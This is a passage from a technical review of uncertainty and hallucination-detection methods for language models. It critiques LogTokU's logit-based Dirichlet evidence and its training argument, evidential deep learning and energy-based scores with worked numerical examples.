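| One weak suggestion | low | one clear leader | repeating "Glucomannan", a product already named in the answer | reliable, despite the lack of knowledge |
| One known answer | high | one clear leader | the fixed phrase "has been" | reliable |
| Several known answers | high | even | a comma that many other words could replace | unreliable, although several tokens would do |

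On this scheme, probability is misleading when the model has only weak evidence for an answer and when it knows several answers. The universe prompt is meant to illustrate the first case and the president prompt the second. The glucomannan example is also plausible on independent grounds, since repetition raised the probability of the wrong chemical name in the ChemAU example too.

However, Ma and colleagues treat the weak suggestion inconsistently. When they introduce it, they warn that the high probability hides a risk. When they score answers to questions, they classify it as reliable, on the grounds that the model lacks knowledge but can still pick out an appropriate answer. Only the case without relevant knowledge then counts as unreliable, so the confident answer about the universe would be accepted, just as it would with a probability score. Applied this way, the framework mainly helps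 to avoid rejecting correct answers that have low probabilities, and is much less help in catching confident errors.

### How badly low probability misleads

There is a proof behind the part of the argument that concerns probabilities. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, compare a model's distribution over answers, p, with the true distribution, p\*, after grouping answers by meaning. They split the total uncertainty as follows:

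CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

The left side is the cross-entropy, the average surprise of someone who relies on p when answers follow p\*. The entropy H(p\*) is its aleatoric part, and the KL divergence, which measures how far p departs from p\*, is its epistemic part.

Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. If both are correct and equally common, the model's distribution p matches the true distribution p\*, and the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If only one is correct, the epistemic uncertainty is log 2, or about 0.69. Since p is the same in both cases, no function of p can distinguish the two. Tomov and colleagues prove this for any number of answers.

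Probabilities work well on ordinary benchmarks because, when a question has exactly one correct answer, the epistemic uncertainty is the negative log-probability of that answer. If a model gives no answer a probability above 0.4, its epistemic uncertainty is at least about 0.92, so a flat distribution implies ignorance. A sharp distribution usually implies knowledge, provided the model is rarely confident and wrong.

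The size of the problem on questions with several correct answers is less clear. Tomov and colleagues report that existing methods fall to near-random performance, while Yang and colleagues find that entropy still works. In their world-knowledge test, entropy's AUROC averaged over six open models was 0.749 on questions with one answer and 0.682 on questions with several. The two groups measure success differently. For the question "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", Tomov and colleagues estimate the true distribution by counting how often each name occurs with the question's subject in text, which gives 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. A model that says Elsa 99 per cent of the time then has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.89, even though it never gives a wrong answer. Correctness matters more for detecting hallucinations, so the near-random results probably overstate the problem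 in practice.

*Why Don't You Know?* gives the cleanest estimate, because it compares versions of the same question. Each of its 539 sets includes a version with one correct answer and a version that accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." Five models were about equally accurate on both versions. The paper evaluates the uncertainty scores with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if discarding the most uncertain answers works no better than discarding at random, and 1 if the scores rank answers perfectly.

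| Score | One correct answer | Several correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 |

All 16 methods in the study became less effective on average when several answers were correct, though none in this table became useless. On Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, however, seven of them did slightly better.

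The same study also found the opposite error. A third version of each question left out essential context, so that no interpretation was more defensible than another. The models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and answered on that basis, with lower uncertainty scores than for ordinary wrong answers. As with the weak suggestion, high probability conceals missing information, but here the information is missing from the question rather than from the model's knowledge.

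### Fixing the problem without raw logits

Defenders of probability scores can reply that choosing tokens or grouping answers better removes the problem, and this is true of much of the everyday variation that Ma and colleagues describe. The comma in their medical answer has a low probability because other words would fit, but a detector can ignore it. Grouping answers by meaning, as in semantic entropy, likewise stops different wordings of one answer from competing. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) presents it as an advantage of LogTokU that it discounts punctuation without extra weighting. But the study also tries a version restricted to semantically important tokens, so choosing tokens may help even if one accepts the argument about logits.

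Neither repair fixes the president example. The 0.377 already belongs to the token that matters most, the start of the name, and a correct grouping by meaning keeps Obama and Lincoln apart because they are different answers. The table above supports this, since semantic entropy lost 0.160 when several answers were correct and plain sequence probability lost 0.163.

Unlike grouping, changing the question can stop correct answers from competing to be the whole response. A prompt that asks for every correct answer at once lets them appear together in one list. Yang and colleagues sampled five such lists per question and measured how well they agreed. On world knowledge, this agreement had an average AUROC of 0.810 for questions with one answer and 0.788 for questions with several, a much smaller drop than for entropy. Another option is P(True), a technique from Kadavath and colleagues in which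 the model judges whether its own answer is true. "Is Barack Obama a correct answer?" has only one right reply, however many presidents there are. This should remove the competition, but the poor results for stated confidence suggest that models do not always judge their own answers well.

A detector can test directly whether several answers come from a vague question. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) scores uncertainty from ten answers, clarifies the question and scores it again. Uncertainty fell most where the question was ambiguous and least where the model lacked knowledge. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) instead adjusts the original uncertainty score using a separate signal of ambiguity. Neither approach fits the prompt "Name a president" very well, because it is already clear and no clarification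 would reduce it to one answer without changing what it asks.

Most of these remedies need further generation or another model. Describing the shape of the distribution more fully requires neither. *LogitScope* (2026) sorts tokens by their entropy and their varentropy, which is the variance of the surprise across candidates. Low values of both indicate a confident prediction, and high values of both indicate several plausible alternatives. The resulting map resembles that of Ma and colleagues but uses only probabilities. This may help in practice if ignorance and multiple answers tend to produce differently shaped distributions, but it cannot separate the question seen 3 times from the one seen 3,000 times if their probabilities are equal. Raw logits are appealing because they might make this distinction in a single pass.

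### From lost support to recorded support

It is well established that a low probability does not necessarily mean the model is ignorant, but this does not show that the logits contain the missing information. The proof by Tomov and colleagues holds the model's distribution fixed and lets the truth vary. The same proof would work with the logits held fixed, because the logits determine the probabilities. Logits can therefore help only if their overall level happens to vary with what the model has learned, which has to be shown by experiment.

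The training argument does not establish that link either. Raising all the logits equally changes no probability, so the loss does not itself reward a higher common level for familiar questions. Ma and colleagues accept a version of this difficulty for distilled models, which are trained to copy a larger model's probabilities. They say that these models lose evidence strength and that LogTokU cannot be used on them. But ordinary training also depends on the logits only through the probabilities they produce, so it is not obvious why the level should be meaningful in ordinarily trained models but not in distilled ones.

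Later work has not always followed this restriction. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) repeats the claim that softmax removes the absolute scale of the evidence, then treats the logits of a distilled proxy as evidence. The proxy is a smaller model that reproduces the responses of a model whose logits are unavailable. Even if the proxy's logits reflect experience, that experience is the proxy's and may differ from that of the model that wrote the answer.

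An image classifier illustrates what logits might add. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2026) compares two images for which the classifier's top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.998. It classified the first correctly but ranked the true label 27th for the second. Despite the similar probabilities, log Z was 32.49 for the first image and 14.08 for the second. Log Z also tended to be lower for harder images across the whole test set.

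This pair of images is suggestive, but it does not show that the probabilities lost the distinction. The second image had a lower probability, so a probability score would also have ranked it as less reliable. Its probability of 0.998 left 0.002 for the other labels, whereas the first image's probability, which rounds to 1.0, may have left a thousand times less. The classifier's labels are also mutually exclusive, so the example does not cover the case that motivated Ma and colleagues, in which several answers are correct.

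Researchers who agree that logits carry evidence strength disagree about how to interpret it. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) cites LogTokU for the idea that softmax may discard the strength of a model's evidence. Its score, Logit Magnitude, adds up the positive values among the largest logits at each token, then averages the highest totals. A higher score is defined to mean greater uncertainty. Zhu, Liu and Zhu reason that tokens with strong positive evidence have a large influence on the response, so their reliability matters most. In LogTokU, Ma and colleagues instead treat larger logits as a sign of more support and therefore less epistemic uncertainty. Raising every logit at a position would make the token look safer under LogTokU and riskier under Logit Magnitude, yet both groups report good detection results.

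## Turning logits into evidence: the LogTokU calculation

Large logits are a good sign in LogTokU but a warning in Logit Magnitude, so the source of LogTokU's interpretation matters. Ma and colleagues took it from evidential deep learning, a method for classifiers that Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir tested on images in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018). An evidential network outputs amounts of support instead of probabilities, and a Dirichlet distribution converts those amounts into measures of uncertainty.

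### A distribution over probability vectors

Softmax produces a single probability vector, such as one third each for the answers a, b and c. A Dirichlet distribution covers every possible vector, including (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), and makes some more likely than others. Sensoy and colleagues compare it to a factory that produces softmax outputs. The more these outputs vary, the less certain the model's probabilities are.

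For K outcomes, the distribution has K positive parameters, α₁ to α_K, and its density at a probability vector p is

D(p | α) = p₁^(α₁−1) × p₂^(α₂−1) × … × p_K^(α_K−1) / B(α)

where B(α) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The sum of the parameters, α₀, is called the strength. The average probability of outcome k is α_k/α₀, so the ratios between the parameters set the average vector, while the strength controls how tightly the distribution clusters around it.

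The Dirichlet's parameters behave like counts. If all of them are 1, every probability vector is equally likely. Each observation of an outcome then adds 1 to that outcome's parameter, because the Dirichlet is the conjugate prior for such data, as *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) explains. The parameters can therefore distinguish the 3 training examples in the thought experiment from the 3,000.

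| Examples seen | Parameters | Average probability of each answer | Standard deviation | K/α₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1, 1) | 0.333 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 3 | (2, 2, 2) | 0.333 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 3,000 | (1001, 1001, 1001) | 0.333 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

The average stays at one third in every row, but the spread around it shrinks. A neural network does not keep counts, so the parameters must come from something else.

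### Training a network to output evidence

Sensoy and colleagues let the network produce the parameters itself. They replace the softmax with a ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result for class k is its evidence, e_k, and the Dirichlet parameter is α_k = e_k + 1. They then divide one unit of belief between the classes and a remainder u, which stands for "I do not know":

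b_k = e_k / α₀ and u = K / α₀

When a network that recognises the ten digits has no evidence, all ten parameters are 1, so α₀ is 10 and u is 1. With 40 units of evidence for one digit and none for the others, α₀ is 50. The belief in that digit is then 0.8, u is 0.2, and the digit's average probability is 41/50, or 0.82. Later papers call u the vacuity and use it to measure epistemic uncertainty.

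The network learns how much evidence to produce from a loss with two parts. The first is the expected squared error between the correct label and a probability vector drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. This part alone allows large amounts of evidence for wrong classes as long as the correct class has more. The second part is a penalty that pushes evidence for wrong classes towards zero. Its weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, so that the network can learn something before the penalty takes full effect.

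Sensoy and colleagues tested the idea by gradually rotating an image of the digit 1. An ordinary softmax network classified it as a 2 between about 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130, both times with high probability. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply from about 50 degrees.

Other functions besides ReLU can produce positive evidence. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a comparison of uncertainty methods, uses the softplus function log(1 + exp(z)), and *probly* (2026), a software library, uses exp(z). For outputs of 6, 5 and 5, ReLU and softplus both give u = 0.158, while the exponential gives 0.004. This difference isn't a problem if the network is trained with the function it will later use, because training can adjust the outputs to suit. When the function is applied only after training, the choice of function largely determines u.

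### The LogTokU steps

LogTokU applies these formulas to language models that had no evidential training. It needs only the logits of one generated answer, so Liang and colleagues class it as a closed-form score, one computed by a fixed formula without training or sampling.

1. At each position, take the K largest logits and treat them as Dirichlet parameters α₁ to α_K, with sum α₀.
2. Compute the aleatoric uncertainty as the expected entropy of a probability vector drawn from this distribution: AU = −Σ (α_k/α₀) × [ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)].
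3. Compute the epistemic uncertainty: EU = K / Σ (α_k + 1).
4. Combine the two into the token's reliability: R = 1 / (AU × EU).
5. Average R over the least reliable tokens in the answer to get the answer's reliability.

The symbol ψ stands for the digamma function, a smooth function that grows roughly like a logarithm. For whole numbers one can avoid it. Let h(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. Then ψ(n + 1) equals h(n) minus a constant, the constant cancels, and the formula becomes

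AU = h(α₀) − Σ (α_k/α₀) × h(α_k)

For logits of 6, 5 and 5, h(16) is 3.381, h(6) is 2.450 and h(5) is 2.283. The average of h(6), h(5) and h(5), weighted by the logits, is (6 × 2.450 + 10 × 2.283)/16 = 2.346, so AU is 1.03. The highest possible value for three candidates is log 3, or 1.10.

The formula for EU is simpler than it looks. The sum of (α_k + 1) over K candidates is K times the mean logit plus K, and dividing K by this gives

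EU = 1 / (1 + mean of the K largest logits)

As long as each token's mean top-K logit is above −1, ranking tokens by EU therefore gives the reverse of ranking them by that mean. The Dirichlet distribution provides a way to interpret EU but adds no information beyond the mean.

The two formulas also treat the logits differently. AU uses a logit as the parameter α_k, whereas EU uses it as the evidence e_k and adds 1, as Sensoy and colleagues do. Adding 1 in both formulas would raise AU from 1.03 to 1.05 in the example above. The inconsistency makes little difference when the logits are large.

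### Four sets of logits

The invented logits below, with K = 3, correspond to Ma and colleagues' four cases: no relevant knowledge, one weak suggestion, one known answer and several known answers. The probabilities and entropies come from a softmax over these three logits alone.

| Logits | Top probability | Entropy | AU | EU | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 5, 5) | 0.58 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.158 | 6.1 |
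| (14, 4, 3) | over 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.82 | 0.125 | 9.8 |
| (30, 20, 19) | over 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.06 | 0.042 | 22.6 |
| (28, 27, 27) | 0.58 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.035 | 26.1 |

EU can differ between sets of logits that have the same softmax distribution, as Ma and colleagues want. The logits (6, 5, 5) and (28, 27, 27) have the same distribution because each number in the second set is 22 higher, but EU is more than four times as high for (6, 5, 5). The logits (14, 4, 3) and (30, 20, 19) also share a distribution, but EU is three times as high for (14, 4, 3).

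AU works much less well. It is meant to detect whether the candidates are evenly matched, but it gives nearly the same value for (30, 20, 19), where one token is almost certain, as for (28, 27, 27), where three tokens share the probability. The near-certain (30, 20, 19) even has a higher AU than the split (6, 5, 5). No threshold on AU can therefore separate the two near-certain sets from the two split sets, although entropy does so easily.

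AU depends on the ratios between logits, while softmax depends on their differences. Under softmax, a lead of 10 makes a token about 22,000 times as probable as its nearest rival, whatever the level of the logits. But with logits of (30, 20, 19), the highest is only one and a half times the second, so LogTokU's Dirichlet distribution gives the leading token an average probability of 30/69, or 0.43. Adding the same amount to every logit brings their ratios closer to 1 and moves AU towards its maximum, which is why AU rises from 0.82 for (14, 4, 3) to 1.06 for (30, 20, 19). AU therefore depends on how much support there is as well as how it is divided, and the same increase in logits that raises AU lowers EU.

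EU mostly determines the product. Across the four rows, AU varies by a factor of 1.3 and EU by a factor of 4.5, and the reliability ranking matches the ranking by mean logit exactly. The the highest-ranked row is (28, 27, 27), which is a good result if the prompt was "Name a president" but a bad one if the three candidates are rival founding years for a village. Real logits may vary more in shape than these, in which case AU would have more influence.

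Ma and colleagues illustrate their four cases with an example answer that shows sharper contrasts than the formulas alone would produce. Before displaying the scores, they set every AU and EU value below the answer's average to zero and rescale the rest to run from 0 to 1. A word with several tokens gets its tokens' highest value.

Using exponentials would solve the problem with AU. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) sets each Dirichlet parameter to the exponential of a rescaled logit from CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. With the right scaling, the average probability α_k/α₀ then equals the model's softmax probability. Applied to the table, plain exponentials would give AU values of about 0.97 for both split sets and 0.001 for both near-certain ones. However, EU would shrink to about one in a trillion for (28,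 27, 27), and (30, 20, 19) would replace it as the most reliable set. Unlike LogTokU, Lu and colleagues' method also uses evidence strength in training, because it fine-tunes CLIP with an objective that compares whole Dirichlet distributions.

### Choosing K and handling negative logits

Ma and colleagues use K for two separate settings: the number of candidate tokens at each position and the number of unreliable tokens averaged to score the answer.

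The number of candidates, K, affects which tokens look well supported. With K = 2, EU is 0.100 for the logits (14, 4, 3) and 0.118 for (8, 7, 7), so the first set, which has one clear leader, looks better supported. With K = 3, the values are 0.125 and 0.120, and the order reverses. A larger K generally favours positions where many tokens have similar scores. With K = 1, AU is always zero, so the reliability formula divides by zero.

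Ma and colleagues use only the largest logits because a vocabulary contains many tokens with very low logits, which they regard as noise. This also makes negative parameters less likely, but it does not rule them out. The Dirichlet distribution requires positive parameters, and even the top logits of an ordinary language model can be zero or negative. For logits of 2, −1 and −4, the denominator of EU is 3 + 0 − 3 = 0, so EU is undefined. If the lowest were −5, EU would be −3, which is meaningless as an uncertainty. Adding 10 to every logit would make both sets usable without changing any probability, so the formula depends on a constant offset in the logits that the model's probabilities do not determine.

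*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* applies ReLU to the top logits, an option that Ma and colleagues mention but consider naive. This avoids negative parameters but can make an uncertain token look reliable. For example, logits of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 give probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, which is close to a three-way guess. ReLU turns the logits into 0.2, 0 and 0. Because only one parameter is nonzero, LogTokU's formula gives an AU of zero and infinite reliability. Sensoy and colleagues avoid this by adding 1 after the ReLU. Lu and colleagues also keep every parameter at 1 or above, partly because digamma-based measures become unstable near zero.

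Ma and colleagues tested the other setting, the number of tokens averaged over the answer, with a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. LogTokU's AUROC was 0.657 with only the least reliable token, 0.798 with the 25 least reliable and 0.691 with all of them. Scores based on log-probability and entropy also did best with 25. The main results for this model use 25 tokens, so they may slightly overstate every method's performance.

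### Evidence without evidential training

In evidential deep learning, a large output indicates strong evidence because the loss penalizes evidence that does not help classify the training data. Ma and colleagues accept that this penalty is what ties the evidence to epistemic uncertainty, which nobody can observe directly. To apply the idea to language models, they argue that ordinary cross-entropy training contains a similar penalty. They rewrite the cross-entropy loss as an evidential loss plus a remainder, which they describe as a constraint on the size of the logits.

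The rewriting is algebraically correct, at least where the logits are large enough for the logarithms to be defined, but it does not show that the loss penalizes the logits' common level. The paper's own example compares the logits (20, 18) with (30, 28), which both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first token is correct, the parts of the loss are as follows.

| Part of the loss | (20, 18) | (30, 28) |
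|---|---|---|
| Evidential loss | 0.644 | 0.660 |
| Remainder | −0.517 | −0.533 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.127 | 0.127 |

Raising both logits by 10 increases the evidential loss by 0.016 and reduces the remainder by the same amount. The two changes always cancel because the total depends only on the probabilities. The gradient with respect to the logits is also identical in the two columns, so training would push both pairs in the same direction by the same amount. One could split any loss this way without changing how the network learns.

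Ma and colleagues also offer a theorem that evidence accumulates during training. In one training step, the correct token's logit rises by exactly as much as the others fall in total, so the sum over the vocabulary stays the same. If the correct token is among the top K, the top-K sum includes the whole rise but only part of the fall, so it goes up and EU goes down. They treat each logit as if training could adjust it separately. In a real network, all logits come from shared weights, so a step on one question also moves the logits for others.

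Even if the theorem holds, it does not support the thought experiment. The top-K total rises only because tokens outside the top K lose probability, and they soon have little left to lose. Suppose a, b and c have each reached a probability of one third, with almost none left on any other token. Training steps on the three answers then cancel, as they do for "Barack" and "George" at one half each. The remaining thousands of examples would add almost nothing to the total, so a question seen 3,000 times need not end up with much more "evidence" than one on which training reached the same probabilities sooner.

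### Criticism of evidential learning itself

Researchers dispute whether evidential networks measure epistemic uncertainty even when they are trained as intended, and this dispute also applies to LogTokU. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that the usual losses favour false certainty. In their simplest example, a coin has landed heads once and tails once, and a network describes the chance of heads with a two-outcome Dirichlet distribution. The log loss per toss, averaged over that distribution, is 1.00 for parameters of (1, 1), 0.72 for (10, 10) and 0.693 for (1000, 1000). These values would be the same for a thousand evenly split tosses, so the loss keeps falling as the parameters grow even though two tosses are very weak evidence that the coin is fair.

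A penalty such as the one Sensoy and colleagues use stops the parameters from growing without limit, but its strength influences the network's estimated uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues trace the difficulty to the data. Coin tosses can reveal the true chance of heads because that chance produces them, but they can't reveal a true Dirichlet distribution, which describes somebody's beliefs about that one fixed chance. In a more general paper, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) conclude that there seems to be no loss that rewards faithful estimates of epistemic uncertainty in the way that log loss rewards faithful probabilities.

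Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, work out what many of these networks learn instead. They point out an error in the 2022 proofs, but their own analysis supports a similar conclusion. With unlimited data, the best Dirichlet parameters for class k are

α_k = 1 + ν × p(k | x)

where p(k | x) is the true probability of the class and ν is the inverse of the penalty's weight, which the researcher chooses. With three classes and ν = 100, the strength is 103 and the vacuity 0.029 for every input that resembles the training data, however many examples there were. Shen and colleagues also trained networks on datasets of different sizes. Accuracy improved with more data, but the reported epistemic uncertainty hardly changed, whereas real epistemic uncertainty should shrink.

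A further test compares the network's reported uncertainty with how much its predictions would vary if it were retrained on new data. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) ran this test on a simulated two-class problem. They drew 100 training sets, trained an ordinary network on each and recorded the spread of the predictions. The evidential networks' confidence bands differed substantially from this spread at 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, and changing the weight of the penalty did not fix the mismatch.

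Defenders mostly reply that the method is useful even if its numbers are not literally correct. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, describe the version for predicting continuous quantities as a heuristic. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a study of how people click on search results, accepts the theoretical objections but still uses evidential learning, and stops training early to keep the distributions from collapsing to a point. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) defends high uncertainty away from the training data as a design choice. Jürgens and colleagues themselves concede that many tasks need only a ranking. This probably explains why the method gets good results at spotting unfamiliar inputs.

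### Which criticisms apply to LogTokU

The objections about false certainty and fixed targets do not apply directly to LogTokU, because they concern losses that compare a Dirichlet distribution with an outcome, and language models are not trained on such a loss. Their training also has no penalty weight ν to set the evidence strength. This is hardly an advantage for LogTokU, since it leaves the training objective with no target for the strength.

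An objection about identifiability does apply to LogTokU, almost unchanged. Jürgens and colleagues prove that if the loss depends only on the average vector of the Dirichlet distribution, many different strengths fit the data equally well. In their simulation, networks trained without a penalty on the same 1,000 examples, but from different random starting weights, had widely varying Dirichlet parameters. In the networks they consider, these parameters are exponentials of the outputs, so the average vector is the softmax and the log loss is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a language model. LogTokU uses the logits without exponentiating them, but the model is trained with the same loss, which leaves the common level of the logits just as undetermined.

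LogTokU's EU, too, can work well for detecting hallucinations without having an absolute meaning, as long as wrong answers tend to have higher values. An evidential network's penalty gives some reason to expect a sensible ranking, but LogTokU has no such penalty. Evidential detectors can also be trained on top of a language model. *UT-ACA* (2026) compares such detectors, which learn from labelled tokens and use hidden states, with simple logit scores from Llama 3.1 8B. The better of the two binary evidential detectors reached a mean accuracy of 71 per cent, against 57 per cent for the standard deviation of the top ten logits. The labels and hidden states may account for most of that gain, and the comparison did not include LogTokU.

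Shen and colleagues would also question what the ranking measures, since they argue that evidential networks are best understood as detectors of inputs unlike the training data. If logits work the same way, a low total would indicate an unfamiliar prompt, not necessarily a wrong answer. A popular myth is familiar but false, and a false statement in the prompt can strongly support a false reply. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* gives an example of the latter with Qwen2.5-7B. Asked who the president of the United States was, the model answered "Joe Biden", which was correct when it was trained. When the prompt claimed that an "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model named him as president, with higher logits than before.

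## Energy scores built from unnormalised logits

A score that detects unfamiliar inputs can still be useful, and researchers built one from logits several years before LogTokU. They called it energy, after the physical principle that a system is more likely to be in a low-energy state. In machine learning, an energy is a number that is lower for more plausible inputs or outputs. Unlike probabilities, energies don't have to sum to one. Like LogTokU, energy scores keep the common level of the logits, but they don't need a Dirichlet distribution.

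### Spotting unfamiliar images

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) uses the free energy, −log Z, to detect images unlike those a classifier was trained on. Here Z is summed over the labels instead of a vocabulary. A network trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle will still give one of those labels to a photograph of a house number, often with high probability. A high free energy (a low log Z) marks the image as unfamiliar. In the paper's example, the top probability was 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for a house number, but log Z was 11.19 for the familiar image and 7.11 for the house number.

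With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, the top softmax probability wrongly accepted an average of 51 per cent of unfamiliar images across six collections, and free energy accepted 33 per cent. The AUROC, which covers all thresholds, rose only from 0.909 with the softmax score to 0.919 with free energy, and free energy did worse on two of the six collections. With a classifier for 100 kinds of object, the AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.796.

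Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the ten-label network to keep energy below one bound for familiar images and above another for a separate set of unfamiliar ones. This cut wrong acceptances to 3 per cent. The fine-tuning sets a target for the level of the logits, which ordinary classifier training does not.

The first argument that energy should work even without this step is that free energy can define a probability density over inputs, with low-energy inputs being the likely ones. But any function of the input could define a density, and ordinary training never fits this density to the data.

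The second reason is that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs. Whether it does depends on how predictable the labels are. If we treat each logit as separately adjustable, a small training step changes log Z in proportion to

p_y − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where p_y is the probability of the correct label. Suppose there are two labels with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If the first is correct, log Z rises by 0.08 units, and if the second is correct, it falls by 0.72. Photographs of this kind nearly always have one correct label, so log Z keeps rising once the network favours it. But if the two labels really occur 90 and 10 per cent of the time, the average change is 0.9 × 0.08 − 0.1 × 0.72 = 0. Text is often like the second case, because the same words can continue in several ways. The argument is therefore weaker for language models than for image classifiers.

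### What energy adds to log-probability

A language model also chooses from a list at each step, so both kinds of energy carry over. The free energy of a position is −log Z, and the energy of a chosen token is its negated logit, −z. Since a token's log-probability is z − log Z,

−z = −log p − log Z

Token energy is therefore the token's surprise plus the free energy of its position. The textbook example with four candidate words shows the effect of raising every logit by 10.

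| Score | Formula | Value for "all" | After adding 10 to every logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | log Z − z | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Entropy | log Z − average logit, weighted by probability | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Token energy | −z | −1.20 | −11.20 |
| Free energy | −log Z | −2.01 | −12.01 |

The entropy formula comes from *E-LANG* (Akbari, Banitalebi-Dehkordi and Zhang, 2022), an early use of free energy with language models. Its system answers easy inputs with a small model and sends those with high energy to a large one. It uses energy rather than surprise or entropy because those two don't depend on the overall level of the logits. However, for its main models, *E-LANG* computes energy from an extra classification layer trained for each task, so its results are only weak evidence about a language model's own logits.

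Two tokens with the same probability can differ in energy only if log Z differs between their positions. Log Z is therefore the only information that token energy adds to token probability. To show that this information helps, an experiment has to compare energy with the log-probability of the same tokens.

*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, 2026) makes this comparison on a different task. For each of 1,323 scientific papers, seven open models scored the paper's actual hypothesis and fifteen incorrect alternatives, given the background and the research question. Each candidate received two scores, the mean surprise of its tokens and their mean energy. Across both scores and all models, the actual hypothesis came first in 33 per cent of cases, while GPT-5 put it first in 17 per cent when asked to rank the candidates. The best single result, 53 per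 cent, came from energy with a Llama model of only 1 billion parameters, but Rajwal and colleagues picked it out afterwards from 14 combinations. They report that energy helped some models substantially and failed for others, and they do not know why.

Some hallucination studies use free energy alone as a baseline. *D²HScore* (2025) averages it over the positions of an answer, and *HIDE and Seek* (2025) describes it as a measure of how likely the input is. Free energy at a given position does not depend on which token the model chooses there. After "The 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature went to", for example, it is the same whether the next word is "Jon" or "Haruki". A correct and a wrong answer can therefore differ in free energy only at later positions, so it is better suited to judging prompts than individual tokens.

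### Semantic Energy

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025), by LogTokU's lead author and a partly different team, combines token energy with repeated sampling. It is meant to catch wrong answers that every sample repeats, which semantic entropy misses. The method has four steps.

1. The model generates n answers to the same question.
2. The answers are grouped by meaning, as in semantic entropy.
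3. Each answer gets the average of its tokens' negated logits.
4. These averages are added up within each group and divided by n, and every answer in the group receives the result as its uncertainty.

Semantic Energy needs several generations and a way to group them, so it is not a single-pass method. Liang and colleagues likewise class it among methods that vary the output.

The last step divides by all n answers rather than by the size of the group, so the score equals the group's share of the answers multiplied by its average energy. How much each factor counts depends on the common level of the logits. Suppose five answers to one question all agree and have a mean logit of 18, which gives a score of −18. For another question, four of five answers agree and have a mean logit of 25, which gives 0.8 × −25 = −20. The second group looks more reliable, since a lower score means less uncertainty.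 Adding 100 to every logit would change no probability, but the scores would become −118 and −100, and the order would reverse.

Ma and colleagues justify using logits by arguing that softmax divides by the wrong total. The model sums scores over its own vocabulary, whereas the right total would include everything that could come next in the real world. They assume this real-world total is the same at every position, so they can drop it and compare logits alone. Nobody can measure the total, so the assumption is hard to check. If log Z, the log of the model's own total, were also the same at every position, mean energy and mean log-probability would rank single answers identically.

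The experiments tested Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B on two sets of short factual questions, CSQA in Chinese and TriviaQA in English. The last two columns cover only the questions on which all sampled answers agreed.

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Semantic Energy, AUROC | Semantic Energy when all agree | Share wrong when all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, CSQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 | 44% |
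| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 | 25% |
| ERNIE, CSQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 | 23% |
| ERNIE, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 | 14% |

Semantic Energy did better in every row, by between 0.028 and 0.059. The last column shows a high share of wrong answers, so the problem it addresses is real, at least for Qwen3 on Chinese questions. Semantic entropy scores 0.50 when all the answers agree, because it gives every such question the same value of zero. The paper highlights an average gain of 13 points on these questions, but any score with some information about correctness would beat that baseline. An AUROC between 0.589 and 0.667 is modest, although confident errors are the hardest kind to detect.

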